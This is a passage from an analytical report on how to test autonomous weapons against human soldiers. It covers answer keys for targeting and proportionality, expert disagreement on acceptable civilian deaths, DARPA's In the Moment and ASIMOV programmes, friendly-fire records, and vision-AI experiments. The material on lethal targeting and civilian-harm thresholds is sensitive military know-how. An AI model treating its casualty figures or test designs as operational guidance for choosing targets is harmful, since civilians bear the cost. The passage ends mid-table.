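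Lawyers sometimes disagree about a person's status even when they know exactly who he is and what he is doing. For example, they disagree about when a civilian who drives ammunition towards the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so about whether an attacker must count his death as civilian harm. Testers therefore can't assume that a scene has one right answer just because they staged it.

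Testers should at least record which kind of question each trial depends on. A weapon that distinguished rockets from flour 99 times in 100 would have shown that it can recognise cargo, but not how it would treat the family.

### What was true and what a commander could have known

In August 2021 an American drone crew who believed they were attacking Islamic State militants killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the data and intelligence the strike team had at the time. He found no violation of the law of war, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes him blaming "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". An answer key based on who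 the victims actually were would mark the strike as a false attack, while one based on Said's review would mark it as a lawful mistake.

Lawyers often ask whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have made the same decision (the "reasonable commander" standard). This standard fits the wording of the proportionality rule, which Chatham House (2018) quotes as covering attacks "which may be expected to cause" civilian harm.

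A German case shows how much detail such a judgement can involve. In September 2009 Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank, and the fighters had villagers siphon off the fuel. A German colonel ordered American jets to bomb the tankers, and the bombs killed civilians, including two brothers aged 12 and 8. Germany's federal prosecutor nevertheless concluded that the order was lawful, according to the judgment excerpted by Rešlová in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*.

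The prosecutor noted that it was nearly two in the morning, during Ramadan, and that the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. The colonel's staff had called an informant at least seven times. He kept saying that only insurgents were there, and he had been reliable a few days earlier. Video from the aircraft matched his description, but it couldn't show who was a civilian, because the Taliban dressed like everyone else. The colonel had also rejected the pilots' suggestion to fly low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. The prosecutor accepted this too, because a warning might have let the fighters escape.

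Establishing who died is harder. An Afghan commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians. The UN mission in Afghanistan settled on 74 civilian deaths, according to *Collateral damage in court*, by the Norwegian institute CMI. The prosecutor thought the bombs had probably killed or injured only about 50 people, mostly Taliban. Testers who took their scenes from real strikes would face disputes like this one.

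When comparing a weapon with soldiers, it is better to score their choices against what was true than against what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. Suppose a machine with a poor camera attacks a man on crutches because a crutch looks like a rifle in its blurred picture. The reasonable commander standard might excuse this mistake, and it would excuse more mistakes if the camera were worse. But scoring only against the truth can reward carelessness. A crew that fires at every house without checking will usually be right if most of the houses in the test contain enemy troops.

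Testers could therefore score each decision against the staged truth and also ask reviewers whether it was reasonable given the information supplied. The army could then tell whether preventing false attacks requires better information, because any reasonable commander would have made them, or a better weapon, because no reasonable commander would have.

The reviewers would have to decide how sure a commander should have been. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty, partly because armies do not choose targets that way in practice. On their view, it would be wrong for the answer key to require 90% certainty in every scene, even though such a key would be easy to apply.

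Reviewers should also give their verdict before they learn how the scene ended. *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law* (Broude and Levy, 2019) tested whether people can ignore the outcome of a military decision, as the law requires. The study used three invented cases, one inspired by Kunduz. Participants read the same facts about a case, except that some were told no civilians had died and others were told civilians had. Those told of civilian deaths tended to call the decision unlawful, while those told of none tended to call it lawful.

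*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes a study of Australian officers, students in Melbourne, and Israeli students with and without combat experience. All four groups showed the bias, but the Israeli students who had been in combat showed it least. Said already knew that ten civilians were dead when he reviewed the Kabul strike, and investigators of real strikes can rarely avoid knowing the outcome. Testers can easily prevent this problem by not telling reviewers what was staged until they have finished.

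### How far experts disagree about proportionality

In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (2019), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel tested whether experts agree about how many civilian deaths a target is worth. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

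Each participant read about two possible attacks in the same war. Country B has invaded country A without justification, and the fighting has lasted two weeks. Country A can now strike the headquarters of B's general staff, which would have considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, which would have tactical value. Both are close to densely populated areas. The chance to attack will probably be gone by tomorrow, and A has no way to gain the same advantage with less harm.

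Participants first said whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian deaths aside. Those who said yes then chose among four answers. They could permit the attack only if it killed no civilians, permit it at almost any cost in civilian lives, name the highest acceptable number of deaths, or say that they couldn't give a reasoned answer. (Some participants first had to judge an attack expected to kill 30 civilians, so that the researchers could see whether that number influenced them.)

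| | Academics | Officers | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the headquarters a legitimate target | 91% | 97% | 74% |
| Median limit on deaths, headquarters | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Middle half of limits, headquarters | 50–500 | 30–200 | 10–100 |
| Called the air base a legitimate target | 89% | 95% | 70% |
| Median limit on deaths, air base | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Middle half of limits, air base | 15–100 | 20–100 | 12–100 |

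The "middle half" leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. For the headquarters, it still covers a tenfold range among academics and nearly a sevenfold range among officers. These figures come only from people who named a number (66 academics and 99 officers for the headquarters).

The experts did understand the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. They agreed much less about how many deaths were acceptable. An academic's field and an officer's combat experience made little difference, but American experts and officers accepted more deaths than the others and disagreed more among themselves. Academics were also swayed by at least one irrelevant detail, such as which target they read about first, while the researchers found no such effect among officers.

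Statman and colleagues counted a group as relatively reliable if the range spanned by the middle half of its answers was no greater than the median answer. When they split the academics and officers by nationality, no group met this standard for either target. The non-American academics came closest on the headquarters, with a range 1.15 times the median, and the American officers were furthest from it, at 5.43 times. The journal version, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, concludes that the findings cast doubt on the protection civilians get even from armies that try to follow the rule. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, had hoped that experts could supply a formula, but found that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

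The Kunduz case suggests how large these differences can be. The German prosecutor added that even if the colonel should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, those deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the advantage of destroying the tankers and killing the fighters. Yet at least half of the officers who named a number would have accepted no more than 50 deaths to destroy an entire army's headquarters.

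The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement, though, because its scenarios describe military advantage only loosely. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who responds to the study in the same volume, suggests that participants may have valued the targets differently. Specifying how many brigades the headquarters commanded might narrow the range of answers.

An officer in battle has to approve or reject one attack with one estimated toll, and rarely has to name the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths. Experts often agree on whether to approve a particular attack. At least three-quarters of the academics and officers who named a limit would permit an attack on the headquarters if it would kill 5 civilians, and at least three-quarters would forbid it if it would kill 1,000. At 100 deaths, most of these academics would permit the attack and most of these officers would forbid it.

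This study was mainly about proportionality, but its first question also tested whether experts agreed on a target's legal status. They largely did, though they were not unanimous even about the headquarters, a textbook military objective. A harder test of agreement on status would include bridges, civilian drivers and people who might be surrendering. A later philosophical article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the experts' disagreement about proportionality casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

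### Ways to build a key

Staging a scene gives the most reliable answer key for questions of fact, because what the testers put in a lorry doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Staging can't help with questions the facts leave unsettled, and some staged facts may be impossible to discover. If neither a camera nor a person can see into a closed lorry, the trial mostly tests guesswork about what is inside.

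For disputed questions of status, testers could ask several lawyers to label each scene separately, before they discuss it, and then measure how well the labels agree. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two lawyers each find a valid target in 10 of 100 scenes, and their labels match in 90 scenes. That sounds impressive, but they agreed on only five of the valid targets. A common measure called Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

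kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two lawyers had each picked a tenth of the scenes at random and labelled them as containing valid targets, they would be expected to agree on 82% of the scenes. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Measuring agreement helps testers see which parts of the key they can trust, but it takes many hours of expert time. High agreement also doesn't prove that the experts are right, especially if they all trained in the same army.

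The simplest way to turn a panel's opinions into an answer key is to take the majority label. Every scene then has one answer, and testers can calculate ordinary error rates. But a five-to-four vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, and the label from a close vote may depend on who happened to be on the panel. If 60% of all military lawyers would hold fire in some scene, a random panel of nine will still have a majority for attacking about 27% of the time.

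Wrong labels also make machines and people look more alike than they are. Suppose a weapon's true error rate is 1% and soldiers' is 3%, but 4% of the labels are wrong, independently of those errors. The measured error rates will be about 4.9% for the weapon and 6.8% for the soldiers. If engineers trained the weapon on labels from the same panel, it may have learned to copy the panel's mistakes, which would make its score too high.

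Testers could instead score each decision by the share of experts who would make it. If 70% of the panel would attack, a decision to attack earns 0.7 points and a decision to hold fire earns 0.3. A participant then loses little for taking the less popular side of a close question and a lot for doing something that almost no expert would do. However, this score measures agreement with the experts, and their most popular answer may not be lawful.

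This method can also favour a machine unfairly when the answers are numerical. Suppose testers accept any limit from 30 to 200 deaths for the headquarters, the range that covers the middle half of the officers' answers. About half of the officers would fail, because the range leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of their answers. A machine that always answered 100 would pass this question every time, but that would not make it a better judge of proportionality than the officers.

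The remaining option is to leave disputed scenes out. For proportionality, testers would keep only the extreme cases, where the expected harm is very small or very large compared with the military value of the target. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind when they banned "excessive" harm. This leaves far fewer disputed answers in the answer key, but if testers drop 300 of 1,000 scenes, the test doesn't cover 30% of the situations they started with, which may still arise in war. Testers should at least publish how many scenes they dropped and why.

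An army could also decide in advance what a weapon must do in disputed scenes, such as hold fire or ask a person. That policy would then define the correct answer, and a tester could score the weapon against it. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a similar rule for commanders, who would not attack when in doubt. They would perhaps limit the rule to conflicts that don't threaten a state's existence, because holding back can also lead to deaths. The same limit might suit a weapon, though sparing a disputed target would still help the enemy if an attack would have been lawful.

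In a response to the experiment, Kremnitzer suggests mock trials, in which lawyers would argue invented cases before judges, to make up for the lack of real court decisions on proportionality. The verdicts could serve as another kind of answer key. Unlike a vote, each verdict would come with reasons, but holding a trial for each of hundreds of scenes would take far too long. Testers might use mock trials for a few typical cases and label the rest by comparison.

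Amichai Cohen, another law professor, thinks proportionality works mainly as a duty of care and was never meant to produce a number. He would ask whether the attacker gathered the available intelligence, planned to reduce harm, warned civilians where possible and investigated afterwards. Some of this is easy to score, such as whether a weapon looked again just before it fired or chose the smaller of two warheads. But an attacker could take every precaution and still kill far too many people, so a test based on his list would also need at least an upper limit on deaths.

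### In the Moment: trust instead of a right answer

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has tried to test algorithms without a right answer. Its In the Moment programme deals with difficult decisions "where there is no agreed upon right answer" (DARPA, 2022). Matt Turek, the programme's manager, explained that ordinary tests of AI need people to agree on the correct outcomes first. In the Moment instead measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of people whom others trust, and whether a close match makes people more willing to let the algorithm decide.

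The programme's first phase used medical triage, in which medics with too few hands or supplies must choose whom to treat first. Researchers describe a medic by attributes such as fairness or aversion to risk. Developers then adjust an algorithm to match those attributes, and testers calculate an alignment score, which measures how well it matches. Finally, triage professionals read a set of decisions and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. They don't know whether the decisions came from an aligned algorithm, an unaligned one or a person, according to I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. The programme defines trust as this willingness to delegate (Turek, 2024).

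The right answer in such a test can depend on which attribute the testers ask the model to display. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents a set of triage scenarios in which each possible answer is labeled with the attribute it displays. The six attributes are following protocol, fairness, aversion to risk, continuing care for a patient, utilitarianism and "moral desert", the idea that some people deserve help more than others. A cautious answer, for example, is correct if the testers ask the model to be averse to risk, but wrong if they ask for the opposite.

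*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, a software company that took part, reports that developers in the first phase could align algorithms with the chosen attributes, and that doing so increased trust and willingness to delegate. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation from the company that evaluated the programme, also reports that alignment predicts trust. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, reports that British and American scientists have since used the programme's methods to study what it would take for medics to delegate battlefield decisions. The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and to attributes that conflict.

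An example in *ALIGN* (2025) shows why a trusted algorithm may still be wrong. A thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unaligned model selects the thief for treatment first. The same model, aligned to a high level of moral desert, selects the other person because he has more "moral merit". A medic who cares a lot about desert might well prefer the aligned model. But if the two were wounded in war, its choice would break the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first.

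Soldiers could trust a targeting algorithm because it makes the same mistakes they do. The American soldiers who mistook children cutting grass in Afghanistan for armed men might have been glad to delegate to a machine that made the same error. Officers who would accept 200 civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters might trust a machine that applied the same limit, while officers who would stop at 30 might not. If two armies with these different limits each had high trust in their own machine, that would show only that each machine matched its army's standards.

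A test of an autonomous weapon could still use a blind comparison. Reviewers who judge whether decisions were reasonable should not know which ones came from a machine. Measuring trust can help predict whether soldiers will use a weapon at all or rely on it too much, but it can't replace counting false attacks.

### ASIMOV: grading how hard a situation is

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) deals more directly with autonomous weapons. Its researchers are trying to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. They are developing tests and are not building the weapons themselves. DARPA (2024) announced that it had awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach.

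The contractors are to build simulations that generate many versions of a scene and make it steadily harder. Saab, the defence company, compares its method of adding stress in small steps to adaptive testing, in which each question depends on the previous answer. For a weapon designed to attack tanks, a tester might begin with a tank alone in a field, then add smoke, a civilian car nearby and finally a crew that may be surrendering. The tester could see at which step the weapon begins to fail, and test soldiers on the same steps.

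A single scale of difficulty would have to combine how hard a person or object is to recognise with how much experts disagree about the right decision. A wounded soldier in fog is hard to recognise, but everyone agrees that he is protected. Experts disagree about whether to attack a headquarters with 100 civilians around it, even when it is in plain sight and easy to recognise. Failing the first scene shows a weakness in the weapon, but in the second it may not be clear what counts as failure.

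Difficulty doesn't always rise with the stakes either. As a tester adds civilians around the headquarters, the decision gets harder at first, as experts start to disagree, and then easier, because nearly everyone would call off the attack. Even a scale that works well only ranks the scenes, so testers still need an answer key for each one.

ASIMOV was still a research effort in the latest public accounts. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* says that the programme, "if successful", will lay the foundation for a benchmark for future systems. Duality AI (2025), a simulation company, announced in May of that year that it was working with two of the teams, CoVar and Kitware. There has been little public news of the programme since, and as of December 2026 there was no sign of a finished scale that weapons testers could use.

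## Which people set the benchmark

An answer key lets testers count a machine's errors, but they also need people to compare the machine with. "As well as a human" could mean as well as an average soldier, a trained specialist, the army's best performer, a whole targeting team with its lawyers, or a person who uses the same software as the weapon. These people make different numbers of mistakes, so whether the machine passes can depend on which of them the testers choose.

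### Five candidates

Suppose a weapon that finds and attacks armoured vehicles has a false-attack rate of 4% and a missed-target rate of 8%. The table compares these rates with five invented human benchmarks.

| Human benchmark | False attacks | Missed targets | Does the machine do at least as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average soldier | 8% | 12% | Yes |
| Trained specialist | 5% | 9% | Yes |
| Best performer | 2% | 5% | No |
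| Whole targeting team | 2% | 15% | Only on missed targets |
| Specialist with the same software | 3% | 6% | No |

The army should name its human benchmark before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, a manufacturer could truthfully quote the first row and a campaigner the third.

The average soldier is a reasonable benchmark for a weapon that would replace riflemen, such as Heller's exhausted recruit. But a weapon that would replace tank gunners or drone crews should be tested against them. Otherwise it could pass by outperforming people who have never done the job.

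No army can put its best gunner in every tank, so the best performer's score is a poor benchmark on its own. The top score in a group is also partly due to luck, as it was for the best tool in DASH-3. Testers should still report how the best people do. If several gunners repeatedly make half as many false attacks as the machine from the same pictures, the pictures contain enough information to avoid many of the machine's mistakes, and the engineers need to improve it.

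It is becoming normal for people to choose targets with the help of software. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days in 2026, using software that combined hundreds of intelligence sources to recommend targets. A test against analysts without such software would compare the weapon with a way of working that those forces no longer use in war.

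The fairest benchmark is usually the people the military would otherwise use for the job, with the equipment they would have. This also fits the legal duty to take precautions, which concerns the alternatives an attacker actually has. The benchmark can differ between two bounded uses of the same weapon. The alternative may be a ship's crew with radar over open sea, and a drone crew with a lawyer on call on a coast road.

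### When the human is a team

Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the American military, describes a strike in Afghanistan that shows why it matters whether testers score one person or a whole team. His report *Redefining Human Control*, published by the research organisation CNA in 2018, uses American operations to examine how people make targeting mistakes.

In February 2010, while an American Special Forces team waited for daylight in Uruzgan province, the crew of a Predator drone watched two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. Analysts at another site, who were trained to interpret the video, told the crew that children were present. The crew gave the troops on the ground more aggressive descriptions, and the troops never heard about the children. Helicopters then fired on the vehicles, which were about 12 kilometres from the team. The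 pilots stopped when they saw people running away in the bright clothes that Afghan women often wear. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

The analysts might have received a perfect score if they had been tested alone, but a test of the whole team would have recorded a false attack. A team can catch one member's mistake, but it can also fail to use what one member knows, as in the Black Hawk shootdown.

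A study that Lewis cites found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, even though the drones had good cameras and precise weapons. Lewis blames the process around the drones, including a complex chain of command and poor information sharing, and he limits the finding to that time and place. A weapon that beat the drone teams of that period might still have done worse than the crewed aircraft.

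If the weapon would take over only the last step of the targeting chain, testers should give it and the human crew the same support from analysts, lawyers and commanders. If it would replace most of the chain, they should compare it with the whole human chain, including lost or misdirected messages.

### What war records can and cannot show

The best-known figure for human error in modern war comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, takes the count from a Pentagon news release of 13 August 1991. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat and injured 72 of the 467 who were wounded. (Trabucco and Heller give the 24% as a share of all casualties, but for deaths and injuries together the share is 17%.)

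The 24% is a share of American losses, and it doesn't measure how often an American who saw a friendly vehicle fired at it. It was high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. If they had killed ten times as many, the same 35 deaths would have been about 3% of the total. The Office of Technology Assessment also mentions comparing the 35 deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy dead, which would put the figure well under 1% but wouldn't give a false-attack rate either.

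Some of the 35 deaths had nothing to do with recognising targets. For example, a missile that malfunctioned in flight killed seven Marines. An Army review of 58 earlier direct-fire incidents, from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, attributed 45% to poor coordination and only 26% to misidentification.

The figures for vehicles look even worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* reports that American ground units destroyed 27 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, 77% of the Army's equipment losses. But it also says these attacks killed 81 Americans, which conflicts with the Pentagon's total of 35 deaths from all friendly fire.

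Records also miss mistakes that nobody noticed. In the Gulf, American tank rounds contained depleted uranium, which left traces on whatever they hit, so investigators could tell when an American tank was responsible. In the Second World War, American warships put dye in some of their shells so that each ship could see where its own shots fell. After night fighting off Guadalcanal, the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found green dye from another American cruiser on 19 hits that they might otherwise have blamed on the Japanese.

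Records are even less likely to include correct decisions not to fire. In one near miss in the Gulf, an American tank unit had heard by radio that all of a second unit's forces were behind it. It destroyed two Iraqi tanks, and minutes later more armoured vehicles appeared ahead, moving in the same direction. A gunner saw the hot wheels of American infantry vehicles in his thermal sight and called out to hold fire. A false-attack rate has to include decisions like his, which a list of casualties leaves out.

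Lewis's best-known finding has a similar limit. He reports that misidentification caused about half of all the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Soldiers therefore often hit civilians because they mistook them for fighters, not only because the civilians were near a real target. But this share doesn't tell us how often soldiers misidentified the civilians they saw. Fifty mistaken attacks could come from 500 encounters with civilians, an error rate of 10%, or from 500,000, a rate of 0.01%.

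Lewis gives no reference for the figure. Nearby he cites a 2010 military study, since declassified as *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, and his own later study, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). Later research covered more cases but had the same gap. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) sorts thousands of incidents in several countries by what went wrong, which could help testers choose scenes, but it covers only known incidents.

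A few figures do have a denominator. A CNA analysis of public data found that about 8% of American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2011 seemed to have caused civilian casualties. The denominator is strikes, so it leaves out every time a crew watched somebody and held fire. The 8% may also include strikes on valid targets that killed bystanders.

Training grounds come closer, because they can record every shot. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, soldiers fire lasers instead of bullets, and sensors register the hits. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that 3.6% of artillery missions there hit friendly forces. Only about a third of the missions hit anything, so friendly forces were hit in roughly one in ten of the missions that hit something. These error rates are real, but they cover artillery missions and don't measure how well anyone tells civilians from fighters.

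CNA's 2018 report recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. To calculate false-attack rates, armies would also have to log each time they held fire.

### Stress, divided attention and guns

In a laboratory, researchers can count every decision, including decisions to hold fire. Trabucco and Heller collect psychological research on why soldiers misidentify targets. A review by James Driskell and colleagues found that stress, especially from the threat of harm, narrows people's attention, weakens their working memory and leads them to decide without checking the consequences. Other research found that people identify targets less accurately when they have to do something else at the same time. A tank gunner, for instance, has to look for targets, operate the gun and listen to the commander.

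Expectations also affect how people identify targets. Research suggests that gunners are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy than for a friend, because they expect to meet the enemy. Lewis describes a similar case near Basra in 2003. Two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was the panels that mark friendly forces. Their controller told them that no friendly forces were nearby, so they decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find. They attacked and killed a British soldier.

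In 2012 Jessica Witt and James Brockmole reported experiments in which people who had a gun to use were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns, and to raise their own weapon in response. An autonomous weapon would not have this bias unless it had learned it from its training data.

These studies help testers decide which conditions to reproduce, but they don't supply a human benchmark for any particular weapon. Trabucco and Heller also quote a figure of 80 to 85% for the share of military accidents of this kind caused by errors of human cognition. That figure doesn't supply a benchmark either because, like Lewis's half, it is a share of accidents and doesn't measure how many decisions went well.

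### The Australian experiments

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people had to shoot or hold fire. The researchers tested whether "vision AI", software that labels objects on a screen, would change people's decisions. They were mostly at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and ran the experiments in August and September 2024 with funding from the Australian Army.

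The participants were trainee officers, 54 in the first round and 27 others in the second. Each played a gunner who protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by remotely controlling a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. They learned from the briefing that both civilians and enemy fighters in the area carried weapons, so they could not identify an enemy by a weapon alone. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot.

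Actors performed the scenes in video clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a stranger in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. The researchers added labels to imitate the software rather than using real software. Each scene had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, which made 12 versions per series. Each participant saw six clips from each series in random order.

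The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone who produced a rifle or gun, and to hold fire if the object was a camera or phone. The labels made no significant difference in the first round. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for the second round, but the labels still made no significant difference.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear pictures | Blurred pictures |
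|---|---|---|
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes the last three rows to the rifle-and-camera series alone, but they average to the scores for all clips.)

The object the stranger held mattered far more. The camera had an unusual shape, and most participants shot the person holding it. For clips with a military outfit and an incorrect label, the researchers' statistical model gives the chance of shooting the camera-holder as about 68% with clear pictures and 80% with blurred ones, both worse than the 50% expected from random choice. Participants also remained very confident when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred pictures than with clear ones.

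Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that participants hesitated to shoot, because they decided correctly 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. That doesn't fit the camera results. The numbers make more sense if 68.9% is the share of *shots* that were correct, which would mean that nearly a third of the shots hit somebody the participants should have spared.

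This experiment tested whether participants followed the gunner's orders, which were stricter than the law of armed conflict. If the stranger in uniform was an enemy soldier, the law would normally allow an attack on him even if he was holding a camera. A wrong shot in the experiment is therefore also not quite a false attack as defined here. A test of a weapon with different orders would need a different set of correct answers.

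### What the null result means for aided people

For several reasons, the experiments don't support testers ignoring the software and using unaided people as the benchmark.

Half of the labels were wrong. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which was sensible. Software that was right 98% of the time might have affected them differently. The researchers suggest a reliability of 80% for future experiments.

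The groups were also small. With clear pictures, participants did 2.7 percentage points better with correct labels than with incorrect ones. Assuming each decision was independent, the true difference could plausibly be from about 5 points worse to 11 points better, so the experiment could have missed a large improvement.

The participants also had time to look. Some said the clips felt slow and the enemy was obvious from the start. People may rely on labels more when they have only two seconds to watch five moving figures. When the pictures were blurred, more participants said that correct labels had helped them, although their scores showed no clear benefit.

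In real operations people have made the opposite mistake and trusted a machine too much. In April 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. An early-warning aircraft had reported the jet as friendly, but according to Lewis, the operator had not been monitoring that information and did not examine the track before switching the system to a mode that allowed it to fire. The system fired seconds later and killed the pilot.

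Testers can't assume that a person using software will do better than either a person or the software alone. If they include assisted soldiers as a third group, those soldiers need the real software, with its real error rate, and enough practice to learn when it fails.

The way people use the software also matters. Suppose the machine has the false-attack and missed-target rates in the first table, 4% and 8%, and an unaided specialist has rates of 5% and 9%. If they attack only when both judge the target valid, and their errors are unrelated, the false-attack rate falls to 0.2% but the missed-target rate rises to about 16%. In practice their errors will often be related, since an oddly shaped camera, for example, may look like a rifle to both.

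### The same information, or each side's own sensors

A weapon may carry a thermal camera and radar while the crew it would replace has binoculars. Testers can give the weapon and the crew the same pictures to learn which interprets them better, or let each use its own sensors to learn which would do better in the field as currently equipped.

It is worth testing the machine both on the same pictures as the crew and with its own sensors. Suppose the crew makes false attacks in 6% of trials and the machine in 7% when they see the same pictures, but the machine's rate falls to 3% when it uses its own sensors. The machine's advantage then comes from its sensors, and the army might get much of it by giving the crew a thermal camera.

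Both sides should also get the background reports they would have in the field, and some of these should be false. In the near miss in the Gulf, the report that all friendly forces were behind the unit was wrong, and the gunner had to trust his thermal sight over the radio.

### Time, fear and fatigue

The crew and the machine should have the same time limit, set by the situation. If a rocket launcher will drive away in 40 seconds, each gets 40 seconds. A machine that reaches an answer in one second can use the other 39 to look again, and that advantage should count.

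Laboratory tests tend to overstate how well people would choose targets in battle, because participants are safe and rested and have only one task. The Australian participants sat at a screen for about 20 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that this left out the fatigue of battles that last for hours. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, so those pressures wouldn't lower its score. But smoke, damaged sensors and jamming make the task harder for machines in battle, and a laboratory test that leaves them out overstates how well the machine would perform.

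Testers can reproduce some of the strain on people. They can keep a crew awake overnight, add heat and noise, and make the gunner answer the radio while searching for targets. They can also lead the crew to expect an attack. The American soldiers who shot at the girls cutting grass in Afghanistan had been attacked every day for the previous week, according to Lewis. A tester could stage several ambushes in a row before sending in a group of farmers.

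Testers can't create a real fear of death, because no ethics committee would allow it. Laser exercises like those in California recreate some of the confusion and competition of combat, but participants know they will survive. Testers should therefore assume that soldiers probably score better in a calm test than they would in combat, but they should not invent a correction for the difference. People can also be careless in a test because nobody will die. More than four-fifths of the Australian participants had played shooting games, and some may have treated the clips like a game.

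### A machine can afford to wait

Fear also changes when people shoot. Suppose a soldier and a machine would each mistake a spade for a rifle 10% of the time at 300 metres, but only 2% of the time at 100 metres. If the object is a rifle, a soldier who waits for a better look may die, so he has a reason to fire at 300 metres. The machine, as Arkin pointed out, has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait until the person is closer. It will then make fewer false attacks than the soldier, even though it is no better at telling a spade from a rifle.

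In a laboratory the soldier can wait too, because he risks only a lower score, so the test gives him the machine's main advantage. Requiring an answer at 300 metres instead takes that advantage away from the machine. Testers should let both wait but make waiting risky for the soldier, for example by ending his part in the exercise when an enemy hits him.

The test should use the settings that the army intends to use in war, so that the machine doesn't get credit for waiting longer before it fires than the army would allow. If the machine is guarding a patrol, waiting puts the patrol in danger, and a commander may order it to fire early. Some machines are also expensive enough that an army would rather not risk losing them by waiting.

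People can sometimes wait before firing, too. The Office of Technology Assessment found that in many of the Gulf War incidents the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have taken more time. Stricter rules about when to fire might have saved some lives, though the Office warned that fighting more slowly could have let the Iraqi forces escape. Before counting a machine's ability to wait as an advantage, an army should check how soldiers perform when ordered to wait.

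### Equal practice

Developers may train a weapon on many thousands of pictures and adjust it for months, while the Australian participants had a briefing of about ten minutes. Most had never operated a remote weapon, even in training, and few had been in combat, so their scores are a poor guide to how well experienced gunners would do.

A workable rule is to train the human crew and the weapon as fully as each would be trained before going to war. Giving both the same number of pictures would not make their practice equal, since people learn from far fewer examples than machines do. The crew should know the equipment, the controls and the rules of engagement, and neither side should have seen the test scenes.

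Soldiers also need practice at holding fire. After the Gulf War, the US Army began to put stray friendly vehicles into its exercises so that crews could learn when not to shoot. A crew that had met only enemy vehicles in training would probably shoot too readily in a test. A machine could then beat it because of a gap in training that a few weeks of exercises might fix.

Better procedures can also improve human performance. After an attack in 2009 that killed at least 26 Afghan civilians, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations. It spent more time learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and it placed snipers in advance so that troops would need bombs less often. Lewis reports that the civilian casualties it caused fell over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. A human benchmark measured before those changes could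 have been too low a standard for a machine a few years later.

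## What scenarios and data the test needs

Once an army has chosen the human crew its weapon must match, it needs scenarios to test both on. These come from a scenario bank. The bank's contents limit what testers can conclude from a score.

### From the approved use to a list of conditions

Testers should start with the limited use that the army wants to approve, such as attacking armoured vehicles in open farmland, by day, within 30 minutes of launch. They should then list whatever could differ between attacks.

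| Condition | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
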